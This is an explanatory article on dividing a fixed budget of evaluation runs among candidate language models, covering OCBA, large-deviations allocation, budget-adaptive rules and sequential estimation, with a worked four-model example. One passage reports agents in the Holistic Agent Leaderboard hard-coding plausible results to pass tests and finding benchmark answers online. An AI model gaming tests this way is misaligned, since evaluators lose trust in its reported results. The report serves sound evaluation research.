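# Allocating a fixed budget of evaluation runs among candidate models when deployment may differ from the test

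## The selection problem and its two distributions

Ranking and selection is the branch of statistics that studies how to choose the best of several options when their quality can only be judged from noisy measurements. The options may be varieties of grain, production schedules in a computer simulation, or language models. A company that wants to build a product on a language model usually has several candidates, which may be different models or one model with different prompts and tools. The company can give a candidate a task and score the result, but a single score is weak evidence because tasks differ in difficulty and the same model may solve a task on one attempt and fail on the next. With k candidates and money for N scored attempts, the company has to decide how many attempts to give each candidate and then choose one.

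Statisticians have good methods for dividing a fixed number of evaluation runs among candidate models when the test tasks resemble the deployment tasks. But the two often differ. For example, a test may consist mostly of short tasks while customers bring long ones. The choice of model then involves two distributions of tasks, one for the test and one for deployment, and results on the first are only indirect evidence of performance on the second.

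### What evaluation costs

Testing is too expensive for the company to run every candidate on everything many times. *Valid Best-Model Identification for LLM Evaluation via Low-Rank Factorization* (Tolochinsky, Tenzer and Romano, 2026) cites two figures that show the expense. A single evaluation on GAIA, a set of questions that call for reasoning, web browsing and tool use, can cost up to $2,829, and a comparison of 9 models on 9 benchmarks cost roughly $40,000. Both figures come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a project led from Princeton University that tests AI agents under common conditions.

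The GAIA figure is taken from *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026), which tabulates HAL's costs. It is the most expensive GAIA evaluation in that table, before any discount for cached input, and the median is $140. The original entry is on HAL's page *o3 Medium (April 2025)*, which lists a cost of $2,828.54 and an accuracy of 28.48% for OpenAI's model o3 running inside HAL's general-purpose agent. GAIA has 165 questions, according to HAL's *GAIA Benchmark* page, so each question cost about $17. With a different scaffold (the prompts, tools and control logic around a model), o3 cost $136.39 and did slightly better, at 32.73%.

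The $40,000 figure comes from *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* by Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), who paid for 21,730 attempts at tasks, at an average of less than $2 each. Running one agent through one benchmark cost an average of $13 on ScienceAgentBench, a set of data-analysis tasks, and more than $450 on Online Mind2Web, a set of web-browsing tasks. These were the lowest and highest averages among the benchmarks. They left Claude Opus 4.1 out of the web-browsing tests because they expected it to cost about $20,000.

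As Tolochinsky and colleagues point out, these prices cover one pass through the tasks, and agents whose behaviour varies between attempts need repeated runs. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) puts the cost of the HAL comparison at about $320,000 with eight repetitions. Repetition is necessary when candidates are close. In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), a benchmark of 32 program-optimisation tasks, the variation between repeated runs was too large for one run per task to rank agents a few points apart.

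The problem persists with newer models. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much for 5.7 percent more* reports that one run of the Intelligence Index, a collection of benchmarks maintained by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, cost $9,940 for Claude Fable 5 and $4,970 for Claude Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* page lists $10.85 per task for that model, released in September 2026, on a later version of the index. At that price, 4,000 attempts would cost about $43,000.

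### Scores, gaps and the probability of correct selection

A run is one scored attempt by one candidate at one test item, and the budget N is a number of runs. Test items come from the tested distribution, P. The mean score of candidate i, μᵢ(P), is the average it would reach over unlimited runs on items from P. Its variance, σᵢ², measures how widely single scores scatter around that mean. If a run scores 1 for success and 0 for failure, the mean is the candidate's accuracy and the variance is μᵢ(1 − μᵢ), which is largest for a candidate that succeeds half the time. The average of Nᵢ independent runs has variance σᵢ²/Nᵢ, so halving the typical error takes four times as many runs.

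Tolochinsky and colleagues use a slightly different definition, in which the benchmark is a fixed list of items and a model's mean is its average over that list. They never give a model the same item twice, so no uncertainty about its mean remains once it has run on every item. This definition suits someone who wants to know which model is best on the benchmark. Predicting how a model will do on further tasks requires treating the benchmark as a sample from a larger set of tasks, so even a complete pass over it leaves some error.

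The gap of candidate i is δᵢ = maxⱼ μⱼ − μᵢ, the difference between the highest mean and its own. After the last run, the usual rule is to choose the candidate with the highest observed average. The probability of correct selection (PCS) is the chance that this candidate also has the highest true mean, and the probability of incorrect selection (PICS) is 1 − PCS. The fixed-budget problem is to choose the Nᵢ that maximize PCS, subject to N₁ + … + Nₖ = N.

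Suppose four candidates, A to D, share a budget of 4,000 runs, and the test is 80% short tasks and 20% long tasks. A candidate's overall accuracy is the average of its accuracies on the two types, weighted by their shares of the test. Candidate A has an accuracy of 0.86 on short tasks and 0.56 on long tasks, so its overall accuracy is 0.8 × 0.86 + 0.2 × 0.56 = 0.80.

| Candidate | Accuracy on short tasks | Accuracy on long tasks | Overall accuracy on the test | Gap | Variance of one score |
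|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.80 | – | 0.160 |
| B | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.02 | 0.172 |
| C | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.06 | 0.192 |
| D | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.240 |

The company does not know these numbers and has only the scores of its runs. Suppose it gives every candidate 1,000 runs, each on a fresh item. The difference between the observed averages of A and B has a standard error of √(0.160/1,000 + 0.172/1,000), or about 0.018. The true gap of 0.02 is only 1.1 times as large, so by the normal approximation B scores higher than A about 14% of the time. C overtakes A less than once in a thousand trials, and D practically never does. PCS is therefore about 86%, and almost all of the errors come from choosing B over A. Most of the 1,000 runs on D do not help the company choose. Optimal computing budget allocation (OCBA), the best-known method for dividing a fixed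 budget, moves such runs to candidates where they help more, based on each candidate's variance and gap.

PCS counts every wrong choice as equally bad, even though choosing B over A loses two percentage points of accuracy and choosing D loses twenty. Hong, Fan and Luo (2021), in *Review on Ranking and Selection*, describe an alternative measure, the expected opportunity cost, which weights each wrong choice by its gap. Under the equal split it is about 0.3 percentage points, because the likely mistake is choosing B, which loses only two points. A company that would be content with B may find this measure more useful.

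### One problem in two literatures

Hong and colleagues trace ranking and selection to mid-twentieth-century agricultural and clinical trials. Statisticians could test whether several grains had the same yield, or several drugs the same effect. When a test showed a difference, the next question was which one was best. Paulson raised this question in 1949, and Bechhofer's 1954 paper is the usual starting point of the field. Field experiments took a long time, so the early procedures worked in a few large batches. From the 1990s on, computer simulation made it easy to produce samples one at a time, and researchers designed procedures that choose each sample based on the earlier ones. Tests of language models can also be chosen this way.

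Machine-learning researchers arrived at the problem through the multi-armed bandit, a model of a gambler facing several slot machines with unknown payouts. The gambler usually wants to lose as little as possible along the way, so must balance trying new machines against playing the one that looks best. In best-arm identification, a variant of the problem, only the final choice counts. This variant fits model evaluation, where a wrong answer in a test does no harm beyond using up a run. Komiyama, Tsuchiya and Honda (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Algorithms for Fixed-Budget Best Arm Identification*, treat best-arm identification and ranking and selection as the same problem. Simulation researchers call a candidate an "alternative" or "design", while bandit researchers call it an "arm".

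Simulation researchers typically assume normally distributed samples with unknown variances, whereas bandit researchers usually assume bounded samples or samples without heavy tails. Scores between 0 and 1 are bounded, and averages of many such scores are close to normal, so results from both fields are relevant to language models.

### Fixed budget and fixed confidence

Both literatures distinguish two versions of the task. In the fixed-budget version, N is set in advance and the aim is to make the final choice as reliable as possible. In the fixed-confidence version, which Hong and colleagues call fixed precision, the aim is to reach a preset reliability with as few runs as possible. If the company in the example required a PCS of 95% and divided its runs equally, it would need about 2,240 runs per candidate, or nearly 9,000 in all. With only 4,000 runs, it has to accept a lower PCS or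 find a better way to divide them among the candidates.

No procedure with a fixed number of samples can guarantee a 95% chance of selecting the best candidate for every possible set of candidates. If two candidates have exactly equal means, any procedure will select at least one of them no more than half the time. If that candidate's mean were slightly higher, it would be the unique best, but the chance of selecting it with the same number of samples would barely change. Bechhofer addressed this with an indifference zone, in which the user specifies the smallest difference worth detecting and the guarantee covers only cases where the best candidate leads by more than that.

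A related guarantee, the probability of good selection, also covers close cases and counts selecting any candidate within the chosen distance of the best as a success. With a distance of three percentage points, B would be as acceptable as A, and the equal split of 4,000 runs would succeed more than 99.9% of the time. Hong and colleagues note counterexamples in which a procedure meets Bechhofer's guarantee but not the stronger guarantee of good selection.

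Fixed budget and fixed confidence also call for different algorithms. Komiyama and colleagues explain that a fixed-confidence algorithm can adapt to any set of candidates, and that some algorithms are optimal for every set at once. Under a fixed budget, an algorithm that lowers the error for one set of candidates may raise it for another. Learning which set is being tested uses a substantial share of the runs, and no extra runs are available to replace them. Most companies with a set sum to spend on testing face the fixed-budget problem.

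### Choosing the best without measuring the rest

Finding the best candidate is easier than estimating every candidate's score. Suppose A receives 1,000 runs and D only 100. The 95% margin of error on D's accuracy is then nearly ten percentage points, too wide to be useful in a published table of results. Yet the chance that D outscores A is below one in ten thousand. The company would need about 9,200 runs, more than twice its budget, to know D's accuracy to within one point.

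Ndzomga found a similar contrast in data from eight agent benchmarks, when testing whether results on a subset of tasks could predict results on the full benchmark. With the best method of picking tasks, the correlation between predicted and actual rankings stayed between 0.90 and 0.96 across five ways of separating the agents used for picking tasks from those used for checking. Predictions of the scores themselves were much less stable, and the share of variation they explained fell from 0.90 to 0.54. Stable rankings help anyone who only has to choose an agent, but a high rank correlation over a whole table does not guarantee that the best agent is ranked first. In the least favourable of the five settings, about one pair of agents in ten was in the wrong order, and the pairs most easily reversed are close ones such as A and B.

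### Tested and deployed distributions

The deployed distribution, Q, is the distribution of tasks the chosen model will be used for. Candidate i's mean under Q is μᵢ(Q), and the company wants the candidate with the highest μᵢ(Q). PCS as defined above is based on μᵢ(P). In the example, P and Q differ only in the share of long tasks, and each candidate's accuracy on short tasks and on long tasks is the same under both. B is weaker than A on short tasks and stronger on long ones, so B would rank first if deployment included enough long tasks.

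Even the right distribution of tasks is of little use if the score records the wrong thing. Let x̄ᵢ be the observed average of candidate i, and let vᵢ be what the candidate is really worth to the user in deployment, expressed on the same scale as the score. The error in taking x̄ᵢ for vᵢ splits into three parts:

x̄ᵢ − vᵢ = [x̄ᵢ − μᵢ(P)] + [μᵢ(P) − μᵢ(Q)] + [μᵢ(Q) − vᵢ]

The difference x̄ᵢ − μᵢ(P) is sampling error, which shrinks as the number of runs grows. The difference μᵢ(P) − μᵢ(Q) comes from testing on one distribution and deploying on another, and more runs on items from P don't reduce it. The company could spend ten times its budget on such runs and still not know how many long tasks its customers will bring.

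The remaining difference, μᵢ(Q) − vᵢ, arises when the score does not measure what matters. Kapoor and colleagues read through the records of their agents' work, with help from a language model, and found many cases of this. Some agents hard-coded plausible-looking results to pass the tests. In eight cases on AssistantBench, a set of web-assistance tasks, an agent found the benchmark's answers online. Web benchmarks may also give the same score of zero to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks a user's credit card details. Hugging Face cites a customer service example in which an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks in the original version of TAU-bench. More runs would estimate that pass rate more precisely but would not fix the scoring. Ranking and selection reduces sampling error, and reweighting and robust methods address the difference between P and Q,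 but none of these methods corrects a score that measures the wrong thing.

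## How OCBA divides the budget

With an equal split of the 4,000 runs, the company in the example picks the right model about 86% of the time, and B causes nearly all the errors. Moving runs from D to A and B should therefore help, up to a point. Chen et al. (2000) published the rule for dividing the runs, now known as OCBA, in *Simulation Budget Allocation for Further Enhancing the Efficiency of Ordinal Optimization*.

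Hong and colleagues describe the full problem as one of dynamic programming, because every new score can change where the next run should go. OCBA simplifies it by treating the means and variances as known and looking for the best fixed division of the budget. In practice, the user has to estimate these values and update the estimates as scores come in.

### The chance that a rival overtakes the best

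Let b be the best candidate and i one of its rivals. Suppose that runs are independent and that each candidate's observed average follows a normal distribution, which is nearly true of averages over many runs. The difference between b's average and i's average is then normal too. Its mean is the gap δᵢ and its variance is

sᵢ² = σ_b²/N_b + σᵢ²/Nᵢ.

Rival i overtakes b when this difference falls below zero, which happens with probability Φ(−δᵢ/sᵢ), where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable lies below x. For B under the equal split, this is Φ(−1.10), or 0.136.

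A wrong choice happens when at least one rival overtakes b. With several rivals this probability has no simple formula, because every comparison involves b's average. If A has an unlucky set of scores, B, C and D all become more likely to overtake it. OCBA therefore works with the Bonferroni bound, which adds up the pairwise probabilities:

PICS ≤ Σ Φ(−δᵢ/sᵢ), summed over all rivals i.

The sum counts an outcome twice when two rivals overtake b together, so it can overstate the error but never understates it. The sum is 0.137 under the equal split. *A Budget-Adaptive Allocation Rule for Optimal Computing Budget Allocation* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) proves that the sum is a convex function of the budget shares at any budget, so a division that no small change can improve is the best one overall.

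### From the sum to the rule

At the best division, one more run must reduce the sum by the same amount whichever candidate receives it. Otherwise, moving a run from one candidate to another would lower the sum further. A run on rival i sharpens only the comparison between i and b. Differentiating the sum shows that it lowers the error by about

φ(δᵢ/sᵢ) × δᵢ/(2sᵢ³) × σᵢ²/Nᵢ²,

where φ is the standard normal density. A run on b sharpens all the comparisons at once, and its effect is the sum over rivals of

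φ(δᵢ/sᵢ) × δᵢ/(2sᵢ³) × σ_b²/N_b².

Both effects must equal some common value λ. The first condition then says that φ(δᵢ/sᵢ) × δᵢ/(2sᵢ³) equals λNᵢ²/σᵢ² for every rival. Putting this into the second makes λ cancel and leaves

N_b = σ_b √(Σ Nᵢ²/σᵢ²).

This condition holds at any budget. With two candidates, each receives runs in proportion to its standard deviation. If b has k − 1 rivals that all have the same variance as b and receive equal numbers of runs, b receives √(k − 1) times as many runs as each rival.

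The division among the rivals does depend on the budget. Taking logarithms of the first effect gives the condition that

−δᵢ²/(2sᵢ²) + log(δᵢσᵢ²/(sᵢ³Nᵢ²))

is the same for every rival. If the shares stay fixed while the budget grows, the first term grows in proportion to N, but the differences between rivals in the logarithmic term stay the same. At a very large budget the logarithms hardly matter, and δᵢ²/sᵢ² has to be equal across rivals. OCBA adds one more simplification. It assumes that b receives many more runs than any single rival, so that σ_b²/N_b is negligible and sᵢ² is close to σᵢ²/Nᵢ. The result is

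Nᵢ/Nⱼ = ((σᵢ/δᵢ)/(σⱼ/δⱼ))².

OCBA gives each rival runs in proportion to its variance, σᵢ², and in inverse proportion to the square of δᵢ, the gap between its mean and the best candidate's. With equal variance, a rival half as far behind gets four times as many runs. Li and Gao (2022), in *Convergence Rate Analysis for Optimal Computing Budget Allocation Algorithms*, give the shares in closed form. Each rival has the weight βᵢ = σᵢ²/δᵢ², the best candidate has the weight β_b = σ_b√(Σ βᵢ²/σᵢ²), where the sum is over the rivals, and each candidate's share of the budget is its weight divided by the total weight.

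In the example, B's weight is 0.1716/0.02² = 429, C's is 53.4, D's is 6 and A's is 417. Of the 4,000 runs, A receives about 1,842, B 1,895, C 236 and D 27. With this split, the standard error of each rival's average is the same fraction of its gap, a little under one half. The standard error is about 1 percentage point for B, whose gap is 2 points, and 9.5 points for D, whose gap is 20.

The assumption that the best candidate receives far more runs than any rival fails here, since B receives slightly more than A. Cao and colleagues show that the assumption becomes more accurate as the number of candidates, k, grows. If the variances stay within fixed limits, the ratio of any rival's runs to the best candidate's is at most of order 1/√k. A company comparing four models, two of them nearly tied, is far from the conditions that make the assumption accurate.

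### The decay rate

Glynn and Juneja (2004), in *A Large Deviations Perspective on Ordinal Optimization*, arrive at almost the same allocation by another route, which does not require normal scores. They fix the share αᵢ = Nᵢ/N of each candidate and ask how fast PICS shrinks as the budget grows. PICS is at least as large as the biggest pairwise error and at most k − 1 times as large. Each pairwise error shrinks exponentially, so the constant factor k − 1 has no effect on the exponent, and the rival with the slowest-shrinking error determines the decay rate. For normal scores the rate is

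min over rivals of δᵢ² / (2(σ_b²/α_b + σᵢ²/αᵢ)),

and PICS shrinks roughly like e raised to the power −N × rate. The best shares make this minimum as large as possible. At the optimum the terms are equal for all rivals, because otherwise the user could raise the smallest term by moving runs from a rival with a larger one. The condition on N_b is the same as before. If α_b is much larger than the other shares, its term drops out and the solution reduces to OCBA.

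Exponential decay also explains why choosing a candidate takes fewer runs than measuring its accuracy. Doubling the equal split to 8,000 runs would narrow the margin of error on A's accuracy by only 29% but reduce B's chance of overtaking A from 0.136 to 0.060.

The rate holds for a static oracle, which knows the true means and variances and fixes each model's share of the budget in advance. Li and Wan (2026) prove in *Large Deviations in Ranking and Selection* that it does not in general hold for procedures that must learn these values.

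For scores that are not normal, Glynn and Juneja replace the formula with the smallest value over x of α_b I_b(x) + αᵢ Iᵢ(x). The function Iᵢ(x) measures how unlikely it is that candidate i's average over many runs ends up near x, and the minimum picks out the value at which the two averages are most likely to meet. If a run can only succeed or fail and the success rate is q, then

I(x) = x log(x/q) + (1 − x) log((1 − x)/(1 − q)).

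In one of their two numerical examples, the best candidate fails 92% of the time and two rivals fail 99% of the time. The correct share of the budget for the best candidate is 49%, but the normal formula gives it 66%. In the other example, the failure rates are 50% and 60%, and the two formulas agree to within a tenth of a percentage point. The normal formula is therefore safe for candidates with middling accuracies, but on a very hard benchmark, where the best model solves 8% of the tasks and the others 1%, it would give the rivals too few runs.

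Researchers disagree on whether batching solves this problem. Cao and colleagues justify the normal assumption by grouping scores into batches, whose averages are close to normal. Glynn and Juneja point out that batching multiplies every function Iᵢ by the same number, so the optimal shares don't change. The normal formula still gives the wrong shares, because the decay rate depends on rare outcomes far from the mean, where even batch averages are not close to normal.

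Glynn and Juneja also derive a guarantee for success-or-failure scores that needs no normal approximation. If the best candidate leads by at least δ, an equal split keeps PICS below ε when

N ≥ k log((k − 1)/ε) / (−log(1 − δ²)).

For the four candidates, with δ = 0.02 and ε = 0.05, this comes to about 40,900 runs, compared with nearly 9,000 under the normal approximation. Part of the difference is because the guarantee holds for every set of accuracies with that gap, including the worst one.

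### The 4,000 runs under each division

The table compares four ways of dividing the budget in the example. The last row shows the division that minimizes the Bonferroni sum for 4,000 runs, without the large-budget approximation.

| Division | Runs on A | B | C | D | Chance B overtakes A | Chance C does | Chance D does | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.136 | 0.001 | <0.001 | 0.137 |
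| OCBA | 1,842 | 1,895 | 236 | 27 | 0.067 | 0.023 | 0.018 | 0.108 |
| Glynn and Juneja | 1,896 | 1,959 | 131 | 14 | 0.064 | 0.064 | 0.064 | 0.191 |
| Smallest sum | 1,734 | 1,744 | 451 | 71 | 0.074 | 0.004 | <0.001 | 0.078 |

OCBA halves the chance that B overtakes A, but the sum of the chances for all of A's rivals falls only from 0.137 to 0.108, because C and D now have so few runs that either could come out ahead by luck. The division with the best decay rate does worse than the equal split at this budget. Its rate is nearly twice as high, but it does better than the equal split only with a budget of somewhat more than 6,000 runs. It does better than OCBA only beyond 120,000 runs, when the chance of error under either division is below one in a quadrillion.

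Equalizing the exponents makes every rival about equally likely to cause a mistake, which wastes runs when some rivals take few runs to rule out. Starting from OCBA's division, moving 44 runs from B to D would cut D's chance of overtaking A from 0.018 to about 0.0003 and raise B's by only about 0.001. The logarithmic term in the optimality condition accounts for this difference in the runs needed, but the large-budget argument leaves it out. At 4,000 runs, the term is still large enough to change D's allocation by a factor of more than two.

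The errors that OCBA adds are also the ones that lose more accuracy. The expected opportunity cost is about 0.6 percentage points under OCBA, compared with 0.3 under the equal split and 0.2 under the division with the smallest sum. A company that cares more about lost accuracy than about PCS would do better with the equal split than with OCBA at this budget. Li and Gao note that the large-budget conditions also minimize expected opportunity cost asymptotically, but 4,000 runs are too few for that result to help.

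### Adjusting the shares to the budget

Cao and colleagues illustrate the effect of the budget with three candidates whose results are normally distributed, with means of 1, 2 and 3 and a standard deviation of 6. The lowest mean is the best. They searched exhaustively for the shares that maximize PCS itself, which they estimated by simulation. The last row below shows the OCBA formula's shares for the same candidates.

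| Budget | Share of the best | Share of the second | Share of the worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 runs | 10% | 35% | 55% |
| 50 runs | 32% | 36% | 32% |
| 200 runs | 40% | 36.5% | 23.5% |
| 500 runs | 43.6% | 39.6% | 16.8% |
| OCBA, any budget | 45.2% | 43.8% | 11.0% |

With 20 runs, the worst candidate should receive eleven and the best two. As the budget grows, the shares move closer to OCBA's, but even at 500 runs the worst candidate should receive 50% more than OCBA would give it.

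To obtain a formula that follows this pattern, Cao and colleagues keep the logarithmic term. They still assume that the best candidate receives far more runs than any rival, and they replace the logarithm of each share with a straight-line approximation around OCBA's share. Each rival then receives its OCBA allocation multiplied by

(λ − 2 log βᵢ) / (1 + N/S),

where S is the sum of the OCBA weights and λ is the number that makes the runs add up to N. The factor is smaller for a rival with a large weight, which is hard to distinguish from the best, and larger for one that is easy to rule out. All the factors approach 1 as the budget grows. Below a certain budget the formula would give some rival a negative number of runs, so they use the shares for that threshold budget instead.

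For the four models and 4,000 runs, the factors are 0.94 for B, 1.71 for C and 2.51 for D. The allocation becomes about 1,754 runs for A, 1,776 for B, 403 for C and 67 for D. The summed error is 0.079, close to the minimum of 0.078, even though the assumption about the best candidate's runs fails here too.

Cao and colleagues built two procedures on the formula that estimate the means and variances as scores arrive. At every step, final-budget anchorage allocation (FAA) computes the shares for the whole budget, and dynamic anchorage allocation (DAA) computes them for the number of runs made so far plus one. With 1,000 runs and ten candidates whose scores were normally distributed, an equal split selected the best candidate 87.6% of the time, OCBA 95.0%, FAA 96.7% and DAA 96.9%. With 50 candidates, DAA reached 95.3% after 3,000 runs, while OCBA reached 94.7% after 5,000.

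The difference was largest in a test with 500 candidates. After 10,000 runs, OCBA selected the best candidate 65.8% of the time and DAA 81.7%. After 80,000 runs, the figures were 83.4% and 95.4%. An equal split had reached 78.0% by then, so OCBA had lost most of its advantage over it. In most of the tests, a rule that chooses each run for its immediate benefit matched or beat FAA and DAA at the smallest budgets. With ten candidates and 50 runs, it selected the best one 49.2% of the time, against 47.4% for FAA. Four of the five test problems used exactly normal scores and the fifth used averages that were approximately normal, so the results are little evidence of how these rules perform when runs are scored 0 or 1 and accuracies are very low or high.

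### A series for the probability of correct selection

The decay rate describes PICS only up to a factor that shrinks more slowly than an exponential. It also leaves out the number of close rivals, since ten equally strong ones give the same rate as one. Shi, Peng and Tuffin (2024), in *Series Expansion of Probability of Correct Selection for Improved Finite Budget Allocation*, supply the missing factor by extending a 1960 result of Bahadur and Rao on the tails of sample averages. With zᵢ = δᵢ/sᵢ, their approximation for normal scores is

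PICS ≈ Σ [exp(−zᵢ²/2) / (zᵢ√(2π))] × (1 − 1/zᵢ² + 3/zᵢ⁴ − …).

The decay rate describes only the exponential. The division by zᵢ and the series in brackets depend on the size of the budget, and the sum depends on the number of rivals.

For normal scores, each term is the standard expansion of Φ(−zᵢ), so the formula approximates the same Bonferroni sum that OCBA starts from. The formula is more useful for other distributions, such as exponential waiting times, where the pairwise error is harder to compute. But the theorem requires each score to have a smooth enough probability density. A score that can only be 0 or 1 has no density, so the theorem doesn't cover success-or-failure tests, and a company using them would have to use the normal version as an approximation.

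The paper's allocation policy, finite computation budget allocation (FCBA), keeps a chosen number of the correction terms and minimizes the resulting sum. Before each run, it checks whether the current leader has more runs than the condition on N_b requires. If not, the leader gets the next run; otherwise, the run goes to the rival for which one more run would reduce the approximate error most.

Keeping no correction terms worked about as well as keeping two, and slightly better than keeping four when the budget was small. Shi and colleagues explain that the sum counts an outcome more than once when several rivals overtake the best together, and that these outcomes can matter more at small budgets than the corrections. In the four-model example, the target allocation without corrections is about 1,747, 1,763, 422 and 68 runs, again with a summed error of 0.078. This is nearly the same division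 as the budget-adaptive formula gives, because both approximate the same minimum.

In their main experiments, Shi and colleagues gave each method 1,000 runs to divide among 50 candidates with normally distributed results, under six combinations of means and variances. FCBA had the highest PCS in all six. It led OCBA by 0.8 to 2 percentage points when the means were evenly spaced and by 7 to 10 points when they were drawn at random, for example 91.6% against 81.3% with equal variances. A procedure based on Glynn and Juneja's conditions had a lower PCS than OCBA in every case. Li and Gao likewise found that OCBA can match or beat the large-deviations version with few samples, and may fall behind it with a large enough budget.

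The series can also estimate the PCS of a finished test, though poorly when runs are scarce. With 100 candidates and 1,000 runs, the estimate averaged 63.8%, while the true PCS was 84.9%. With 5,000 runs, the estimate averaged 98.0%, close to the true PCS of 98.3%.

### When more runs on the best candidate do harm

None of these rules works well when the budget is so small that the observed averages are almost pure noise, which Shi and colleagues call a low-confidence scenario. PCS can then fall as the best candidate receives more runs. Suppose ten candidates have nearly equal means. If all ten averages are equally noisy, the best candidate comes first about one time in ten. If its average is very precise and the other nine are noisy, each rival has about an even chance of landing above it, and the best candidate comes first only about once in 500 trials. The Bonferroni sum misses this effect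 because it adds up each rival's chance of landing above the best candidate without accounting for how often several do so together.

Shi and colleagues tested a version of FCBA that stops giving runs to the leader when such joint errors appear likely. They used ten candidates whose means differed by steps of 0.001, with variances of 1 or 2, and gave each method 100 runs after an initial ten per candidate. The modified version gave less than 5% of the 100 runs to the best candidate, and its PCS rose as the runs accumulated. PCS fell under every other method, including OCBA, which gave the best candidate more than a third of the runs. The differences mattered little, since the equal split ended with a PCS of about 13%, only slightly better than choosing at random. With gaps that narrow, a larger budget would help far more than a better division of 100 runs.

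## Allocating while the scores are still unknown

The OCBA formula requires every candidate's mean and variance, but a company that already knew the means would not need to test the candidates. In practice, the company must use early runs to estimate roughly how good each candidate is and decide where to send later runs. The same early runs also count toward the averages on which it bases the final choice. Unlucky early scores can therefore lower a good candidate's average and also divert the runs that would have corrected it.

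### OCBA one batch at a time

*Analyzing and Provably Improving Fixed Budget Ranking and Selection Algorithms* (Wu and Zhou, 2018) gives the original procedure for applying the formula to estimates. The user sets the total budget N, the number n₀ of initial runs per candidate and the batch size Δ.

1. Give every candidate n₀ runs and compute its average and sample variance.
2. Treat the candidate with the highest average as the best, put the estimates into the OCBA formula and compute each candidate's share.
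3. Raise the planned total by Δ and multiply it by the shares to get a target number of runs for each candidate.
4. Bring every candidate that is below its target up to it. A candidate above its target keeps the runs it has, because nobody can refund them.
5. Go back to step 2 until the budget runs out, then choose the candidate with the highest average.

The common advice is to set n₀ between 5 and 20. Li and Gao cite a recommendation to keep Δ below 100, and to make one run at a time when samples are expensive. In their own tests, they selected the best candidate about equally often with batches of 1 and 10.

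Wu and Zhou also study two versions that make one run at a time. One gives the next run to the candidate that is furthest behind its target in relative terms, and the other picks a candidate at random, using the shares as probabilities. In all three versions, the actual shares converge to those OCBA would give if it knew the true means and variances, so early estimation errors don't affect the long-run shares, whatever the value of n₀.

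### When the first batch misleads

Suppose the company starts with 20 runs for each of its four models. A succeeds 13 times, B 17, C 15 and D 12. A's true accuracy is 0.80, so it would succeed 13 times or fewer about 9% of the time. The formula now ranks B first and gives A 13% of the budget, instead of the 46% A would get if the true values were used. Of the next hundred runs, about 55 go to C, 45 to B and almost none to A or D.

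As the estimates for B and C settle near their true accuracies of 0.78 and 0.74, the formula puts most of the runs into telling those two apart, and A's share drops to about 5%. A gets no more runs until the total has passed 400. After that, each new run tends to pull A's average up towards 0.80, which narrows its estimated gap and raises its share. With 4,000 runs, A has plenty of time to recover.

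Recovery depends on A getting at least a few more runs, and Wu and Zhou describe a case in which it never does. Scores are normally distributed. After the initial runs, a weaker candidate leads, and each of the others has a low average and, by chance, scores that lie very close together. OCBA gives few runs to a candidate whose scores hardly vary. A trailing candidate's share of the budget can't exceed its estimated standard deviation divided by the leader's. If this ratio is below n₀/N, the candidate's target never rises above the n₀ runs it already has. Its estimates then never change, the leader receives the whole remaining budget, and the wrong candidate is selected unless the leader's average falls below that of another candidate.

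This is unlikely, but the probability shrinks slowly as the budget grows. For n₀ normal scores to have a standard deviation of order 1/N, n₀ − 1 independent deviations must all be that small, which has a probability of order N^−(n₀−1). The same must happen to all k − 1 trailing candidates, so

PICS ≥ C × N^−(k−1)(n₀−1)

for some constant C. With any fixed division of the budget, PICS shrinks exponentially, so even an equal split must eventually do better than OCBA with a constant n₀. The version that picks candidates at random also falls short of exponential decay.

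For most tests with normally distributed scores, the result matters more in theory than in practice. With four candidates and n₀ = 10, the exponent is 27, so doubling the budget divides the lower bound by about 134 million. Wu and Zhou point out that the equal split may overtake OCBA only at a budget where both are almost certain to pick the best candidate.

Success-or-failure scores are a more practical worry. A model that succeeds in all of its first ten runs has an estimated variance of zero. If no other model has a perfect record, it leads with an average of 1, the formula gives it no further runs, and no rival can catch up. With n₀ = 10, there is a chance of more than 11% that exactly one of B, C and D starts like this and A does not. The company would then choose the wrong model however large its budget was. On a very hard benchmark, the formula can instead drop the better model permanently.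 A model that solves 8% of the tasks fails all of its first ten runs 43% of the time, and it can then get no more runs even if its rivals solve only 1%. A simple precaution is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each record when estimating the variance, so that the estimate is never zero.

### A first phase that grows with the budget

Wu and Zhou repair the procedure by making n₀ a fixed fraction of the budget. Take the point halfway between the two highest means. If the best candidate's average stays above this point from its n₀th run onwards, and every rival's average stays below it, the final choice is right however the procedure divides the remaining runs. The chance that an average of r normal scores strays too far shrinks exponentially in r. Adding up these chances for every r from n₀ onwards gives

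PICS ≤ C_b exp(−δ²n₀/(8σ_b²)) + Σ Cᵢ exp(−dᵢ²n₀/(2σᵢ²)),

where δ is the smallest gap, dᵢ is the distance from rival i's mean to the halfway point, and the C's are constants. Because n₀ now grows in proportion to N, the error shrinks exponentially.

The bound is a weak guarantee for a real test. If the company spends a fifth of its 4,000 runs on the first phase, n₀ is 200 and the first exponent is only −0.06, which puts the bound above 1. Wu and Zhou concede that the bound can be loose because it ignores how the later runs are divided.

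Their simulations are more encouraging. On six problems with five or ten candidates and budgets of 200 to 4,000 runs, modified versions of OCBA that reserved a fifth of the budget for the first phase selected the best candidate more often at every budget than ordinary OCBA with ten initial runs per candidate. On two of the problems, ordinary OCBA needed about three times as many runs as the modified random version to reach a PCS of 95%. In both, the best candidate's scores were four or five times as scattered as its rivals'. Accuracies between 0.6 and 0.8 can't produce such large differences in scatter, so a company comparing models like A to D should expect a smaller gain.

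The longer first phase gives D 200 runs, compared with 71 in the division that minimizes the summed error, and raises the lowest possible sum only slightly, from 0.078 to about 0.082. In return, it keeps a misleading estimate from leaving C or D with too few runs. After 200 runs each, the observed difference between A and B has a standard error of four percentage points, twice the true gap, and OCBA divides by the square of the observed difference. If A and B appeared to be half a point apart and the other estimates were correct, the formula would allot C only about 16 of the 4,000 runs. B also leads A 31% of the time at this stage, but that mistake hardly affects the division, because the formula sends most of the runs to the top two in either order.

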